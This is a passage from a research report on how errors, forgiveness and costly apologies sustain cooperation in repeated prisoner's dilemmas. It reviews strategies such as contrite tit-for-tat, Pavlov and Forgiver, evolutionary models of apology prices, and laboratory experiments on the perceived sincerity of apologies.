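With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this reduces to w + w² > 1, or w above about 0.62. A constant defector now exploits the player only every third round, but the pair loses nine points with every accident. The table compares the four rules at these payoffs.

| Rule | Pair's loss from one slip | Pair's loss from one misread move | What a constant defector averages |
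|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 a round until another error | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 3 on average | 2 on average | 2.33 |
| Pavlov | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Prudent Pavlov | 9 | 9 | 2.33 |

Contrition loses the pair less than any other rule after a slip, and it gives defectors the lowest payoff. But if one player misreads a single move, contrition can lose the pair more than any other rule would. Generosity never does badly after either kind of error, but it gives a constant defector more than twice the payoff for mutual defection.

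### When players take turns

In many relationships the two sides take turns. One does a favour, and the other later returns it or fails to. This changes how errors spread. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection, the first copies that, and both keep defecting until another mistake occurs. Pavlov has the same problem when players take turns, although it recovers well when they move at the same time.

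Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared all 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can play in the turn-taking donation game. The most successful was Forgiver, which cooperates after cooperation and defects once after a defection, then cooperates again even if the other side has defected a second time. If Ann and Ben both play Forgiver and Ann defects by mistake, Ben defects in reply, Ann defects once in response, and both then return to cooperation.

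The researchers set b at 3 and c at 1, reversed 5% of moves, and had each player make 100 moves. Two Forgivers earned about 175 points each, compared with 190 for two unconditional cooperators and 105 for two tit-for-tat players. A constant defector earned 148 against a Forgiver, less than Forgivers earned from each other. They then started simulated populations from 10,000 random mixtures of the 26 strategies and let the more successful strategies become more common.

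| Benefit b (c = 1) | Ended in an alliance led by Forgiver | Ended with Grim | Ended with constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 4 | 90% | 7% | 2% |
| 5 | 93% | 3% | 1% |

At b = 3, Forgivers made up 83% of the alliance. They could not hold the population alone, because tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earn slightly more against a Forgiver than another Forgiver does, and so can enter the population. But neither group takes over, because tit-for-tat players do badly with one another and Pavlov players exploit the unconditional cooperators.

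Forgiveness of this kind requires cooperation to be quite valuable. For an endless game with error rate ε, Zagorsky and colleagues prove that constant defectors can't invade a population of Forgivers if

b/c > (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε).

The threshold is 2 when errors are very rare, about 2.3 when 5% of moves misfire, and about 2.6 at 10%.

Forgiver succeeds in the simulations by Zagorsky and colleagues, whereas every turn-taking population in those by Boerlijst and colleagues settled on strategies close to contrite tit-for-tat. The results differ because the players know different things. Zagorsky and colleagues assume that players don't notice their own mistakes, so Ann can't accept punishment for a slip she is unaware of, and none of the 26 strategies is contrite. If players do notice their own mistakes and agree about them, they can use contrition, and the pair loses less.

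### Contrition against generosity

Wu and Axelrod compared the three main remedies in tournaments with random errors and in ecological simulations, which repeat a tournament while the more successful strategies gain a larger share of the population. The program is available on *Coping With Noise* (1996), the University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems' companion page to Axelrod's book chapter on the subject. It plays the rules from the second round of Axelrod's original tournament, which were written for a game without errors. Gevers's bachelor's thesis, *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, reuses the remedies, with a generous player that forgives 10% of defections.

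Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. They also found that Pavlov was not robust.

How well contrition works depends on the partner's rule. Suppose Ann is contrite and Ben plays ordinary tit-for-tat. If Ann slips, Ben retaliates once, she accepts it, and he copies her cooperation. But if Ben slips, Ann punishes him, he copies her punishment in the following round, and she treats that as a new offence, which starts a feud. Ann's contrition repairs her own errors but can't make Ben accept punishment for his. If Ann is generous, she can end the feud whoever started it, and she gets a chance every second round. When Ben slips, the feud lasts 5 rounds on average if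 she forgives a third of defections and 19 if she forgives a tenth. Once most partners are contrite too, they make amends for their own errors, and Ann no longer needs to accept the losses that come from forgiving deliberate defectors.

*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the 63 original programs and reran the tournament. Tit-for-tat won again without noise. When the researchers reversed one move in a hundred, it dropped to 28th place, and average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner, 47th in the original tournament, cooperated on only 61% of its moves. This is less encouraging for generosity than Wu and Axelrod's result, since strategies that cooperated less than their opponents tended to do better. But the entrants had no reason to prepare for errors, as Knight and colleagues acknowledge, and many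 of their programs were easy to exploit. The rerun measures how much noise hurts tit-for-tat, but it doesn't directly compare generosity with contrition.

Mild generosity can help even without errors. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a later tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, a player that forgave a third of defections came third, just ahead of tit-for-tat, and a related generous strategy won. Several entries to the original tournament already had ways of escaping a feud. Otto Borufsen's entry, which plays much like tit-for-tat but tries to break out of mutual and alternating defection, came third in 1980. Among 272 strategies with 1% noise, it finished 25th and tit-for-tat 70th.

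Gevers compared generosity and contrition more directly, in a simulation where players moved around a 50-by-50 grid and played their neighbours. Players used energy to stay alive, died when it ran out, and reproduced when they had plenty. Gevers made the environment harsher by increasing the energy needed to survive or the loss from being exploited, and reversed up to 10% of moves. Harsher conditions favoured more generous players, including one that forgave 60% of defections. Contrite players did best when errors were more frequent or more potential opponents were defectors. This fits the comparison above, because a contrite player gives a constant defector nothing after the opening round. But this is a single simulation in which players could move away from their opponents, so the result may not carry over to fixed partnerships.

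Wu and Axelrod's verdict on Pavlov also needs qualifying. Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, prove that Pavlov can resist invasion by any mixture of other strategies, as long as the invaders stay below a certain share of the population, the players are patient, and errors are rare enough. Strategies that never forgive, such as constant defection and Grim Trigger, lack this property. Wu and Axelrod asked how Pavlov does among a variety of opponents, some of whom exploit it, while Dal Bó and Pujals asked whether a population that already uses Pavlov can keep others out. Wu and Axelrod's result is therefore more relevant to a player who has to deal with strangers.

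### What people do

The experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, in which a computer reversed some of the players' moves, shows how people handle errors they can't identify. Each volunteer played about ten partners in turn, for about eight rounds each. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8, and 30 units were worth a dollar. The researchers called players lenient if they didn't retaliate after the first defection, and forgiving if they retaliated but later tried cooperating again. To measure forgiveness, they took players who had cooperated, suffered a defection and then defected, and counted how often they cooperated in the next round. They also estimated how many people used each of 20 candidate strategies.

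| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Share of moves reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Returned to cooperation after defecting | Used a lenient strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 8 | 32% | 15% | 18% |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 49% | 18% | 62% |
| 2.5 | 1 in 8 | 61% | 33% | 60% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 59% | 32% | 63% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 82% | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | none | 78% | 19% | 40% |

People became lenient once the benefit was large enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but they became more forgiving only at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.5. Errors made them both more lenient and more forgiving, though the effect was larger when one move in sixteen was reversed than when one in eight was. The researchers didn't expect this difference between error rates and couldn't explain it.

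Most lenient players waited for two or three defections before they reacted, rather than forgiving at random as a generous tit-for-tat player does. At a ratio of 4 with one move in eight reversed, the most common cooperative strategy was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row and made up about 20% of play. The researchers found no one who used Pavlov in any of the four treatments with that error rate, even at a ratio of 4, where it is an equilibrium. People were wise to avoid it, because given how the others played, a Pavlov player would have earned about 25 units per partner, while a tit-for-two-tats player earned about 30 and a constant defector 21.

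Fixed leniency can be exploited. A partner who defects every second round never triggers tit-for-two-tats and would average 4 points a round at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Random forgiveness avoids this because any defection may be punished. Yet hardly anyone in the experiment tried to exploit lenient partners, and they would have gained little by it. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, the best strategy that opened with a defection would have earned only 0.2% more than the best cooperative one. At a ratio of 2 the gap was about 5%, so leniency is riskier when cooperation is worth less.

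Many of the volunteers wrote afterwards that they had let a first defection pass because they assumed it was an accident. Kindness doesn't seem to explain the leniency, since those who gave more money to a stranger after the main game were no more likely to overlook a partner's defection.

The experiment provides less evidence about contrition, because contrite tit-for-tat was not one of the 20 candidate strategies. It also did not test perception errors, since both sides saw every move correctly.

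In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) studied a repeated game in which errors sometimes changed players' moves, and each player could send a message stating the move they had intended. Most messages were honest even though they were cheap talk, but most players lied at least occasionally. Communication increased cooperation when the payoffs made cooperating very worthwhile and reduced it when cooperating was less worthwhile. The researchers conclude that cheap talk helps only when players already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

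A stated intention is therefore a poor substitute for the actual intentions that players could see in Rand and Fudenberg's experiment. It helps least when the payoffs are poor, which is also when an injured player would most want to know whether the defection was accidental.

### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends on what kind of error is likely and who the partners are. A player who can't tell slips from misreadings, and doesn't know how the partner will react to punishment, has the most reason to be generous, because generosity limits the damage from both kinds of error. The player can later forgive less if defections continue. The numbers in the table are for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, except in rows that mention b and c.

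| Kind of error | Likely partners | Rule that suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips that both sides see | Players who accept punishment for their own slips | Contrite tit-for-tat | One misread move starts a feud |
| Slips that both sides see | A mixture with many constant defectors | Contrite tit-for-tat | Feuds with tit-for-tat partners who slip |
| Slips or misread moves | Reciprocators with no remedy for errors | Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving less than a third of defections | Constant defectors profit from it |
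| Misread moves | Players using the same rule, with T + P below 2R and long relationships | Pavlov | Constant defectors exploit it every second round |
| Misread moves | Players using the same rule, with w above 0.62 | Prudent Pavlov | Two rounds of mutual defection after every error |
| Slips that the person who makes them doesn't notice, in a game with turns | A mixture, with b at least 2.3 times c if 5% of moves misfire | Forgiver | Grim players and defectors take over when b is low |
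| Slips whose intention the other side can't see | People, with b at least twice c | Overlook the first defection and retaliate after the second | Partners who defect every second round |

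## Setting a price that only a cooperator will pay

A player who can pay the other player, as well as choose moves, loses less in repairing a mistake than one who must do penance. Suppose Ann defects by accident in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Before the next round she pays Ben an apology price γ, and both go back to cooperating. *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models apology as compensation that settles the matter before the players meet again.

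If γ is 1.5, Ann ends the round with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 points and Ben with −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Each would have earned 1 without the slip, so each loses half a point. Under contrite tit-for-tat each would lose a full point, because the penance prevents mutual cooperation in a second round as well.

### The lowest price that deters fakes

A fake apologiser defects in every round and pays for it every time. Against an honest partner who always accepts the apology, the faker collects b, hands over γ, and earns b − γ a round. Two honest players earn b − c each. Faking is therefore the worse choice when

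b − γ < b − c, or γ > c.

The price has to exceed what the defector gained by not cooperating. In any prisoner's dilemma that gain is T − R, so with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the price must be above 2.

Errors leave this bound where it is. Suppose each intended move misfires with probability α. Two honest players then earn (b − c)(1 − α) each, because the apologies they pay each other cancel out on average. The faker earns

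b(1 − α) − cα − (1 − 2α)γ.

The partner cooperates in a share 1 − α of rounds, and the faker cooperates by accident in a share α. The last term is the faker's net payment. The faker owes an apology after being the only one to defect, which happens with probability (1 − α)², and receives one with probability α². For any error rate below one half, the faker earns less than an honest player exactly when γ > c. The table gives each side's average payoff per round when one move in twenty is a mistake. Two honest players would earn 0.95 each.

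| Apology price γ | Fake apologiser earns | Honest partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.85 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2.5 | −0.40 | 1.40 |

At a price of 1, a faker earns as much as an honest player. At 1.5, a faker earns about half as much, but their honest partner also earns about half of what they would with another honest player. The payment makes up the victim's whole loss only when γ reaches b = 2. Above that, Ben earns more from Ann's defections than from her cooperation, which gives him the same motive to invent offences as a two-round penance would.

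### The highest price an honest player will pay

A price is useless if the offender can refuse to pay it without consequence. In Han and colleagues' model, the players can make an agreement before the first round. The player who proposes it pays an arrangement cost k, or the two split the cost if both propose. A player who defects and does not apologise pays the other a penalty δ. The relationship then ends, and neither earns anything more from it.

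After a mistake, Ann can pay γ to apologise and keep the agreement, or let the agreement break and forfeit δ. If γ is greater than δ, letting it break costs her less in that round. Even an honest player will do that if the agreement has no future value to her, either because the game is about to end or because an equally good partner is available. At δ = 2.5, the value Han and colleagues use, and γ = 1.5, she does better to apologise even in a round that might be the last.

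When the relationship is worth keeping, she will pay more than δ. Let V be what the partnership is worth to her from the next round on, and U what she could earn without it. Apologising is the better choice if

γ < δ + w(V − U).

With a 5% error rate and w = 0.9, each player in an honest pair averages 0.95 points per round over ten expected rounds, so V is 9.5. If U is zero, the limit is 2.5 + 0.9 × 9.5, or about 11. The penalty δ is therefore a cautious ceiling on the price of an apology. An honest player will apologise at any price below δ, however short the future is, but above δ her apology depends on how much she still expects to gain from Ben.

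The penalty also deters players who sign the agreement, defect once and leave, which the apology price doesn't. Their payoff is b − δ, which is −0.5 here. A much larger penalty would add little. Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021), in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, review a series of such models and report that penalties stop helping once they reach roughly the arrangement cost plus the benefit of cooperation. They warn that beyond that point, honest players may become unwilling to bear the cost of making agreements. All these models assume that someone can collect the penalty.

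### Apology with and without an agreement

Han and colleagues tested the two prices in a simulated population of 100 players with b = 2, c = 1, w = 0.9, γ = 2, δ = 2.5, k = 1 and a 5% error rate. Players tended to copy others who earned more, and new strategies appeared only rarely, so nearly everyone used the same strategy at any given time. The percentages below are the shares of time the population spent in each state. In the version without an agreement, the arrangement cost and the penalty are zero.

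| Strategy | With an agreement | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Honest apologiser | 75% | 23% |
| Accepts the agreement, defects and never apologises | 6% | 48% |
| Always defects and declines any agreement | 10% | 18% |
| Fake apologiser | 5% | 8% |
| Unconditional cooperator | 4% | 0% |
| Cooperates but doesn't apologise for slips | not included | 2% |

Six strategies chosen at random would each hold the population about 17% of the time, so 23% is a weak result. Fake apologisers do badly in both versions because the price of 2 is well above c. Without a penalty, the players who never apologise prosper instead.

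That result depends partly on how the model treats a broken relationship. The paper describes the relationship as over once a player refuses to apologise, but its published payoff formula, ignoring mistakes in play, gives the unrepentant exploiter an average of (b − δ)/(1 + w) a round. This is what a player would earn by exploiting the apologiser every second round. Without a penalty it comes to 1.05, slightly more than the 1 that two cooperators earn. If the relationship ended after the first offence, the exploiter would collect 2 points once and average 0.2 over the ten expected rounds. The simulation therefore probably makes apology without an agreement look worse than it would be if players left an unrepentant partner.

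The arrangement cost raises the lower bound on the price a little. Honest players pay the whole cost when they propose to a fake, and half of it when they meet each other. Han and colleagues asked when a single honest apologiser is more likely to take over a population of fakes than a single fake is to take over a population of honest apologisers. The answer is

γ > c + 3k(1 − w)/(4(1 − 2α)),

or about 1.08 with their numbers. A long relationship makes the arrangement cost easy to bear. By the same test, agreements are worth proposing in a population that always declines them as long as k is below 2(b − c)(1 − 2α)/(1 − w), which is 18 here.

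The researchers then added tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and Pavlov to the population. The honest apologisers who made agreements remained the most common strategy at every error rate up to 20%, and when the researchers removed them, defectors took over. The best apology price was much higher with an agreement than without one, and it rose steadily with b/c. Honest players who have an agreement with each other can bear a high price because they rarely owe an apology and receive as many as they pay.

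### Letting players choose the price

In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (2015), Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues gave players more freedom. Each strategy specified whether to propose, accept or refuse agreements, whether to cooperate under one, how to play outside one, and whether to apologise. The population again had 100 players, with b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.9, but agreements cost only 0.25 to arrange and the penalty was 4.

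The researchers first studied agreements without apologies, which ended at the first defection. The most successful players proposed agreements, kept them, and defected for the rest of the game once the other side broke one, a strategy they call revenge. Errors reduce its payoff by ending agreements early. When one move in ten goes wrong, both players cooperate as intended in only 81% of rounds, and an agreement that ends at the first defection lasts an average of 3.7 rounds in a game expected to last ten.

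They then allowed a player who had defected to pay γ and keep the agreement alive, and ran the model at a range of prices. The results fall into three zones:

- Below c, fakes take over. They propose or accept agreements, defect throughout and apologise each time. When one move in ten misfires, cooperation falls below the level that agreements reach without any apologies, so an apology that is too cheap does more harm than none.
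- Between c and δ, players who cooperate, apologise for their slips and accept equal apologies do best.
- Above δ, honest apologisers stay in front for some time. With a 10% error rate they lose their lead only at a price of about 7, and then revenge becomes the better strategy again.

The third zone fits the calculation for Ann, who would pay more than the penalty to save a valuable partnership. For this population, the same formula gives an honest player a limit of about 11. The simulated limit is lower partly because apologisers also meet partners who never apologise. An apologiser who slips repeatedly pays such a partner γ each time, but collects δ only once, when the partner slips and the agreement ends.

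Setting the apology price to zero is the same as forgiving without an apology, and it changed little. Forgiving players did better only when the benefit of cooperation far exceeded its cost, much like generous players in the models without payments.

In the last part of the study, each strategy had its own price, γ, and its own acceptance threshold, the smallest payment for which it would forgive, and natural selection acted on both. Players who demanded more than they offered always did badly. When such players are common, they refuse each other's apologies, so every mistake between them ends an agreement. The prices that survived lay in the same range as before. Frequent errors narrowed the range of successful prices and thresholds, since players who rarely make mistakes rarely need either. When b was only slightly larger than c, apology mattered much less.

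The players in this model don't know c. Selection moves their thresholds into the range because players who fake apologies spread whenever thresholds fall too low. A real victim would have to estimate what the offender saved by defecting, and an estimate that is too low encourages another offence.

### When an apology is hard to fake

A victim who can sometimes recognise insincerity can accept a smaller sacrifice as an apology. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, studied this trade-off in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their guilt-prone strategy cooperates until the partner defects, like Grim Trigger, but it gives up γ of its payoff to apologise for its own defections and goes back to cooperating with a partner who apologises convincingly. Their faker always defects and always apologises. Each fake apology succeeds with probability p, and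 after the first failure the partner never cooperates again.

The population can also contain unconditional cooperators, constant defectors and Grim Trigger players. Constant defection is always evolutionarily stable, and so is Grim Trigger as long as apologies cost something. Faking can be stable only if apologies are free, because otherwise constant defectors do the same thing without paying to apologize. The guilt-prone strategy is stable only if it can resist the fakers, which depends on its payoffs.

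Compare both players with someone stuck in mutual defection, who earns 1 a round. A guilt-prone player among others of the same kind earns 1 point more in each of 1/(1 − w) expected rounds. A faker earns 2 points more while the deception lasts, which is 1/(1 − pw) rounds on average, but pays γ in every round of the relationship. Leaving errors aside, guilt-prone players therefore keep fakers out when

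γ > 2(1 − w)/(1 − pw) − 1.

| Chance that a fake apology works (p) | Lowest price, five rounds expected (w = 0.8) | Lowest price, twenty rounds expected (w = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.43 | none needed |
| 80% | 0.11 | none needed |

If fake apologies always succeed, the price must exceed T − R, which is 1 in this game, the same bound as before. In long relationships, even a small chance of detection lowers this bound considerably, because the faker has to pass the test again in every round. The model somewhat understates how hard it is to keep fakers out, because it assumes they keep paying after their apologies have stopped working.

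This condition only determines whether a few fakers can enter a guilt-prone population. To see how often guilt-prone players would take over a mixed one, Rosenstock and O'Connor simulated 10,000 populations that began as random mixtures of guilt-prone players, fakers, unconditional cooperators and constant defectors, with w = 0.95 and one move in a hundred misfiring. Every population ended up either entirely guilt-prone or entirely defecting. The guilt-prone strategy won most often at a price of 0.4 when 95% of fake apologies succeeded, and at 0.2 when 90% did. Both prices are far above the minimum in the table, presumably because fakers are common in a random mixture and guilt-prone players have to do well while fakers are still around. At lower values of p, any price made the guilt-prone strategy less likely to win.

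The researchers also let the cost differ between the two kinds of player, with c for the guilt-prone player and d for the faker. (Everywhere else in this report, c is the cost of cooperating.) They print the condition as c ≥ d, which must be a slip, because they explain that sincere players might get away with paying less, and d is larger in every result with unequal costs. With the guilt-prone player's cost held at 0 or 0.2, raising the faker's cost made guilt more likely to evolve. Raising the guilt-prone player's cost generally made it less likely. In practice, fakers would face a higher cost if people could partly read sincerity and demanded more from those who seemed insincere.

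Guilt can act as a guarantee by being hard to fake and by making people accept costs. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, doubts that the first is enough. Unlike anger and fear, guilt has no typical expression or posture, so an observer can't identify a guilty person by sight. In O'Connor's account, guilt makes people accept costs, and even a slightly reliable expression of it reduces the cost that victims need to demand.

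These models represent the behaviour that guilt tends to produce, not the emotion itself. They also assume that players who apologise for their own defections accept other people's apologies, though the two habits need not go together. Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that they don't explain how the habits became linked. If some players ignored apologies, honest players who apologised to them would lose some of their payoff and get nothing in return.

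### Paying the victim or only paying

In the models of agreements, the injured player receives the price, whereas in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model nobody does. This difference barely changes the deterrent, because a fake apologiser doesn't care who receives the price, but it does affect everyone else. The table uses b = 2, c = 1, γ = 1.5 and a 5% error rate, and follows Han and colleagues' rule that a player owes an apology only after defecting on a cooperator.

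| | Price paid to the victim | Price destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Fake apologiser's average against an honest player | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Honest player's average against a fake apologiser | 0.50 | −0.85 |
| Each player's average when both are honest | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Price above which honest players out-earn fakes in an even mixture, ignoring errors | 1 | 2 |

The last row follows from the payoffs. In a population that is half honest and half fake, an honest player meets each kind equally often. If the victim receives the price, honest players earn more when (b − c) + (γ − c) > b − γ, which reduces to γ > c. If the price is destroyed, the condition becomes (b − c) − c > b − γ, which reduces to γ > 2c. In both cases, rare fakes earn less than honest players once the price is above c, but destroying the price makes it harder for honest players to spread while fakes are common.

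If the price is destroyed rather than paid to Ben, he gains nothing by accusing Ann falsely. This arrangement also describes many apologies better than a payment does. *The evolution of punishment and apology* gives the example of a subordinate monkey that approaches a former opponent after a fight and risks another attack. The opponent gains nothing from that risk.

Okamoto and Matsumura (2000) modelled punishment and apology in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After a defection, a player could give a punishment signal or an apology signal, each at a cost. A strategy that used both was evolutionarily stable under some conditions. In simulations it took over when the cost of punishing was low, or when the cost of being punished or of apologising was high. The cost of apologising had the clearest effect. The strategy could still succeed when one player was dominant and the two faced different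 costs.

Guilt that takes the form of self-punishment is the clearest case of payoff being destroyed instead of transferred to the other player. *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) models players who defect at first, lose γ to guilt, and then cooperate for the rest of the game. Other players feel the same guilt and also lose γ, but keep defecting. The game lasts ten rounds, and players make no errors.

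When players felt guilty about every defection, whatever the partner had done, constant defectors without guilt won at every price. A guilty player who meets such a defector pays, reforms, and is then exploited in every remaining round. The researchers then changed the rule so that players felt guilty only if the partner had cooperated or had also shown guilt. Guilt could now spread, provided that

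c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c),

where Ω is the number of rounds. The lower limit keeps out players who pay for their guilt and go on defecting. It is c and not 2c because in this model two such players also punish themselves when they meet. The upper limit says that the guilt must cost less than the cooperation it makes possible in the remaining rounds.

With b = 2, c = 1 and ten rounds, comparing two strategies at a time gives limits on γ of 1 and 9. With all the strategies present, players who reformed were the most common type only when γ lay between about 1 and 1.5. When b was four times c, the range extended to about 5. The range was smaller still in a version where players felt guilty only after several defections, because each extra defection leaves fewer rounds of cooperation to make up for the guilt.

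### What the payment tells the victim

A victim deciding whether to forgive has to work out from an apology what sort of person is making it. Ho (2012), in *Apologies as Signals*, analyses this with a model from economics in which one person relies on another but cannot fully monitor them or know how suitable they are. In the model, apologies are more frequent in long relationships, early in relationships, and between well-matched partners. Ho also tested the theory in an experiment with a trust game. On VoxEU, Ho gives doctors and patients, home owners and contractors, and investors and entrepreneurs as examples of such relationships. Ho also states there the central result that an apology has to be hard to make if it is to restore trust.

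A price can separate honest players from cheats because forgiveness is worth more to an honest player. Suppose there is no agreement or penalty, and a player who doesn't apologise loses the partner. With b = 2, c = 1, w = 0.9 and a 5% error rate, forgiveness is worth about 8.55 points to an honest player, which is the value of all the cooperation still to come. A player who will defect again in the next round gains only wb, or 1.8 points, before having to pay again. Only the honest player will therefore pay a price between 1.8 and 8.55 points.

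This lower limit is higher than c because the price has to stop even a determined defector from apologising. A price above c makes cheating less profitable than cooperating, which is enough to discourage anyone who is free to choose between them. But at a price of 1.5, a person determined to defect will still apologise, since collecting b and paying γ is better than losing the partner. The apology then doesn't identify determined cheats, although cheats earn less than honest players and so will tend to become rarer in a population that learns.

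An agreement makes the signal even less reliable, because a cheat who has signed one forfeits δ by refusing to apologise. This raises the price at which the cheat would stop paying to wb + (1 − w)δ, or 2.05 when δ is 2.5, which is just above Han and colleagues' price of 2. So a penalty large enough to make honest players apologise also produces some insincere apologies, and a victim who wants to use the payment to tell cooperators from cheats has to ask for slightly more.

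All these calculations assume that both sides know who defected, and the simulations include only implementation errors. If Ben misreads Ann's cooperation as a defection and demands 1.5 points, she may well pay, since she stands to lose much more if the agreement breaks. Her payment would end the quarrel without settling who was right, which contrite tit-for-tat can't do. But it would also reward Ben for his mistake, and a dishonest player could make false accusations to collect the points. If Ben instead misses half of a faker's defections, the faker pays for only half of them, and the price has to exceed 2c to have the same effect.

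## Choosing what to offer: words, money or a promise

The models in the previous section treat an apology as a payment, and in most of them words alone achieve nothing. But many real victims forgive after a few words, and some turn down money. To find out what victims respond to, researchers have staged unfair treatment in laboratories, asked volunteers to imagine a friend letting them down, and worked with companies that had disappointed their customers.

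### Whether cost makes an apology seem sincere

In *Do sincere apologies need to be costly*, Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009) began with a signalling model much like those above, in which only an offender who values the relationship will make a costly apology. They then tested whether victims care about the cost. In their first experiment, 60 Japanese students imagined that a friend had borrowed their electronic dictionary, kept it for a week while they needed it for homework, and returned it with an apology. Half of them read that the friend also bought them lunch. Those students rated the apology 0.88 standard deviations more sincere than the others did, a large difference for a psychology experiment.

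A free lunch might put the victim in a better mood, so the second experiment, with 77 students, used sacrifices that did not benefit the victim. The friend changed a flight to come and apologise sooner, gave up a shift at work, or went to an early class just to say sorry. The difference in sincerity was slightly larger, at 1.04 standard deviations.

In the third experiment, 42 students were told that a partner, whom the researchers had invented, had divided 1,000 yen and left them only 200. Each received the same handwritten apology, in which the partner claimed to have had no choice. Half believed the partner had paid the experimenter 500 yen to send it, and half believed it was free to send. The paid apology seemed more sincere, and only 1 of its 21 recipients sent back a complaint, compared with 7 of the 21 who received the free one. The student who complained after a paid apology added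 that the partner wouldn't really pay.

Victims seem to take a paid apology as a sign of how much the offender values them in particular, rather than of good character in general. Ohtsubo and Watanabe told 20 students that a partner had short-changed two people and paid to apologise to only one of them. The partner's behaviour was the same in both groups, but students who received the paid apology rated its sincerity at 4.56 out of 5, while those who received the free one rated it at 3.45. Hardship alone doesn't have this effect. In a comparison with 93 students, an offender who waited an hour outside the victim's workplace to apologise scored 4.67. One who spent an hour stranded by a train accident scored 3.41, less than the 3.83 for an apology with no hardship.

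A victim can find an apology sincere and still not forgive. In a further study with 70 students, Ohtsubo and Watanabe specified that the friend couldn't have foreseen the harm. The costly apology still seemed more sincere (4.20 against 3.70), but the students were only slightly more willing to forgive (4.06 against 3.83), a difference that could be due to chance. Ohtsubo and Higuchi reported a larger version in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*. It had about 790 participants, and the harm was accidental, ambiguous or malicious. This time cost also affected forgiveness, though less than it affected sincerity, so the earlier result may have come from the small sample.

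The preference for costly apologies doesn't seem to be limited to Japan. In *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere*, Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues asked people in Chile, China, Indonesia, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States to imagine a similar offence, and costly apologies again seemed more sincere than non-costly ones. As the model predicts, people are also more willing to make a costly apology to a partner they value more, according to work by Ohtsubo and Yagi cited in *Checking Boxes for Making an Apology*.

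Most of these volunteers only imagined the offence, which may exaggerate the results. Scientific American's *Apologies Fail to Live Up to Our Expectations* reports a study in which people overestimated how much an apology would help. The ratings also measure victims' opinions of the offender, but a victim who thinks well of someone may still hesitate to trust them with money.

### After accidents and after deliberate harm

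In *On the Acceptance of Apologies*, Fischbacher and Utikal (2010) built a game in which victims could not tell an accident from a deliberate offence. Two strangers start with 60 points each and take turns to answer an easy quiz question, such as which of four cities is the capital of Japan. A player who answers correctly loses 40 points, and the other player gains 120. If Ben answers correctly, Ann does best by answering wrongly. If she does, he can't be sure whether she knew the answer. She can then send him a message, and he can take points away from her, giving up 0.2 of his own for each one.

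Each participant played ten rounds, each with a new partner. The researchers ran five versions. Their table lists 304 participants in total, but their text gives 356. One version had no quiz, and the second player chose whether to help, so any harm was clearly deliberate.

| Version | Victims who punished after silence | Victims who punished after an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz, free messages | 65% | 48% |
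| Quiz, each message costs 5 points | 79% | 58% |
| Quiz, no messages possible | 52% | – |
| No quiz, free messages | 57% | 71% |

After a wrong answer that might have been an honest mistake, an apology made punishment less likely. When nobody could send a message (third row), 52% of victims punished, about as many as after an apology. Victims who could have received an apology and didn't were more likely to punish. Apologising therefore spared offenders the extra punishment for staying silent, but it didn't make victims more lenient than they were when no messages were possible. Victims who punished despite an apology took away as many points as they did after silence.

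When the harm was plainly deliberate, offenders who apologised lost 45 points on average, while those who kept quiet lost 30. Fischbacher and Utikal attribute this to people's dislike of liars, since an apology usually implies that the harm was unintended. They cite an experiment by Skarlicki and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the division or leave both with nothing. Players rejected unfair offers more often when an apology came with them. Children learn to distinguish deliberate from unintended harm when judging apologies at school age. In an experiment by Ohbuchi and Sato, fifth graders accepted apologies only for harm they believed was unintended, while second graders accepted them either way.

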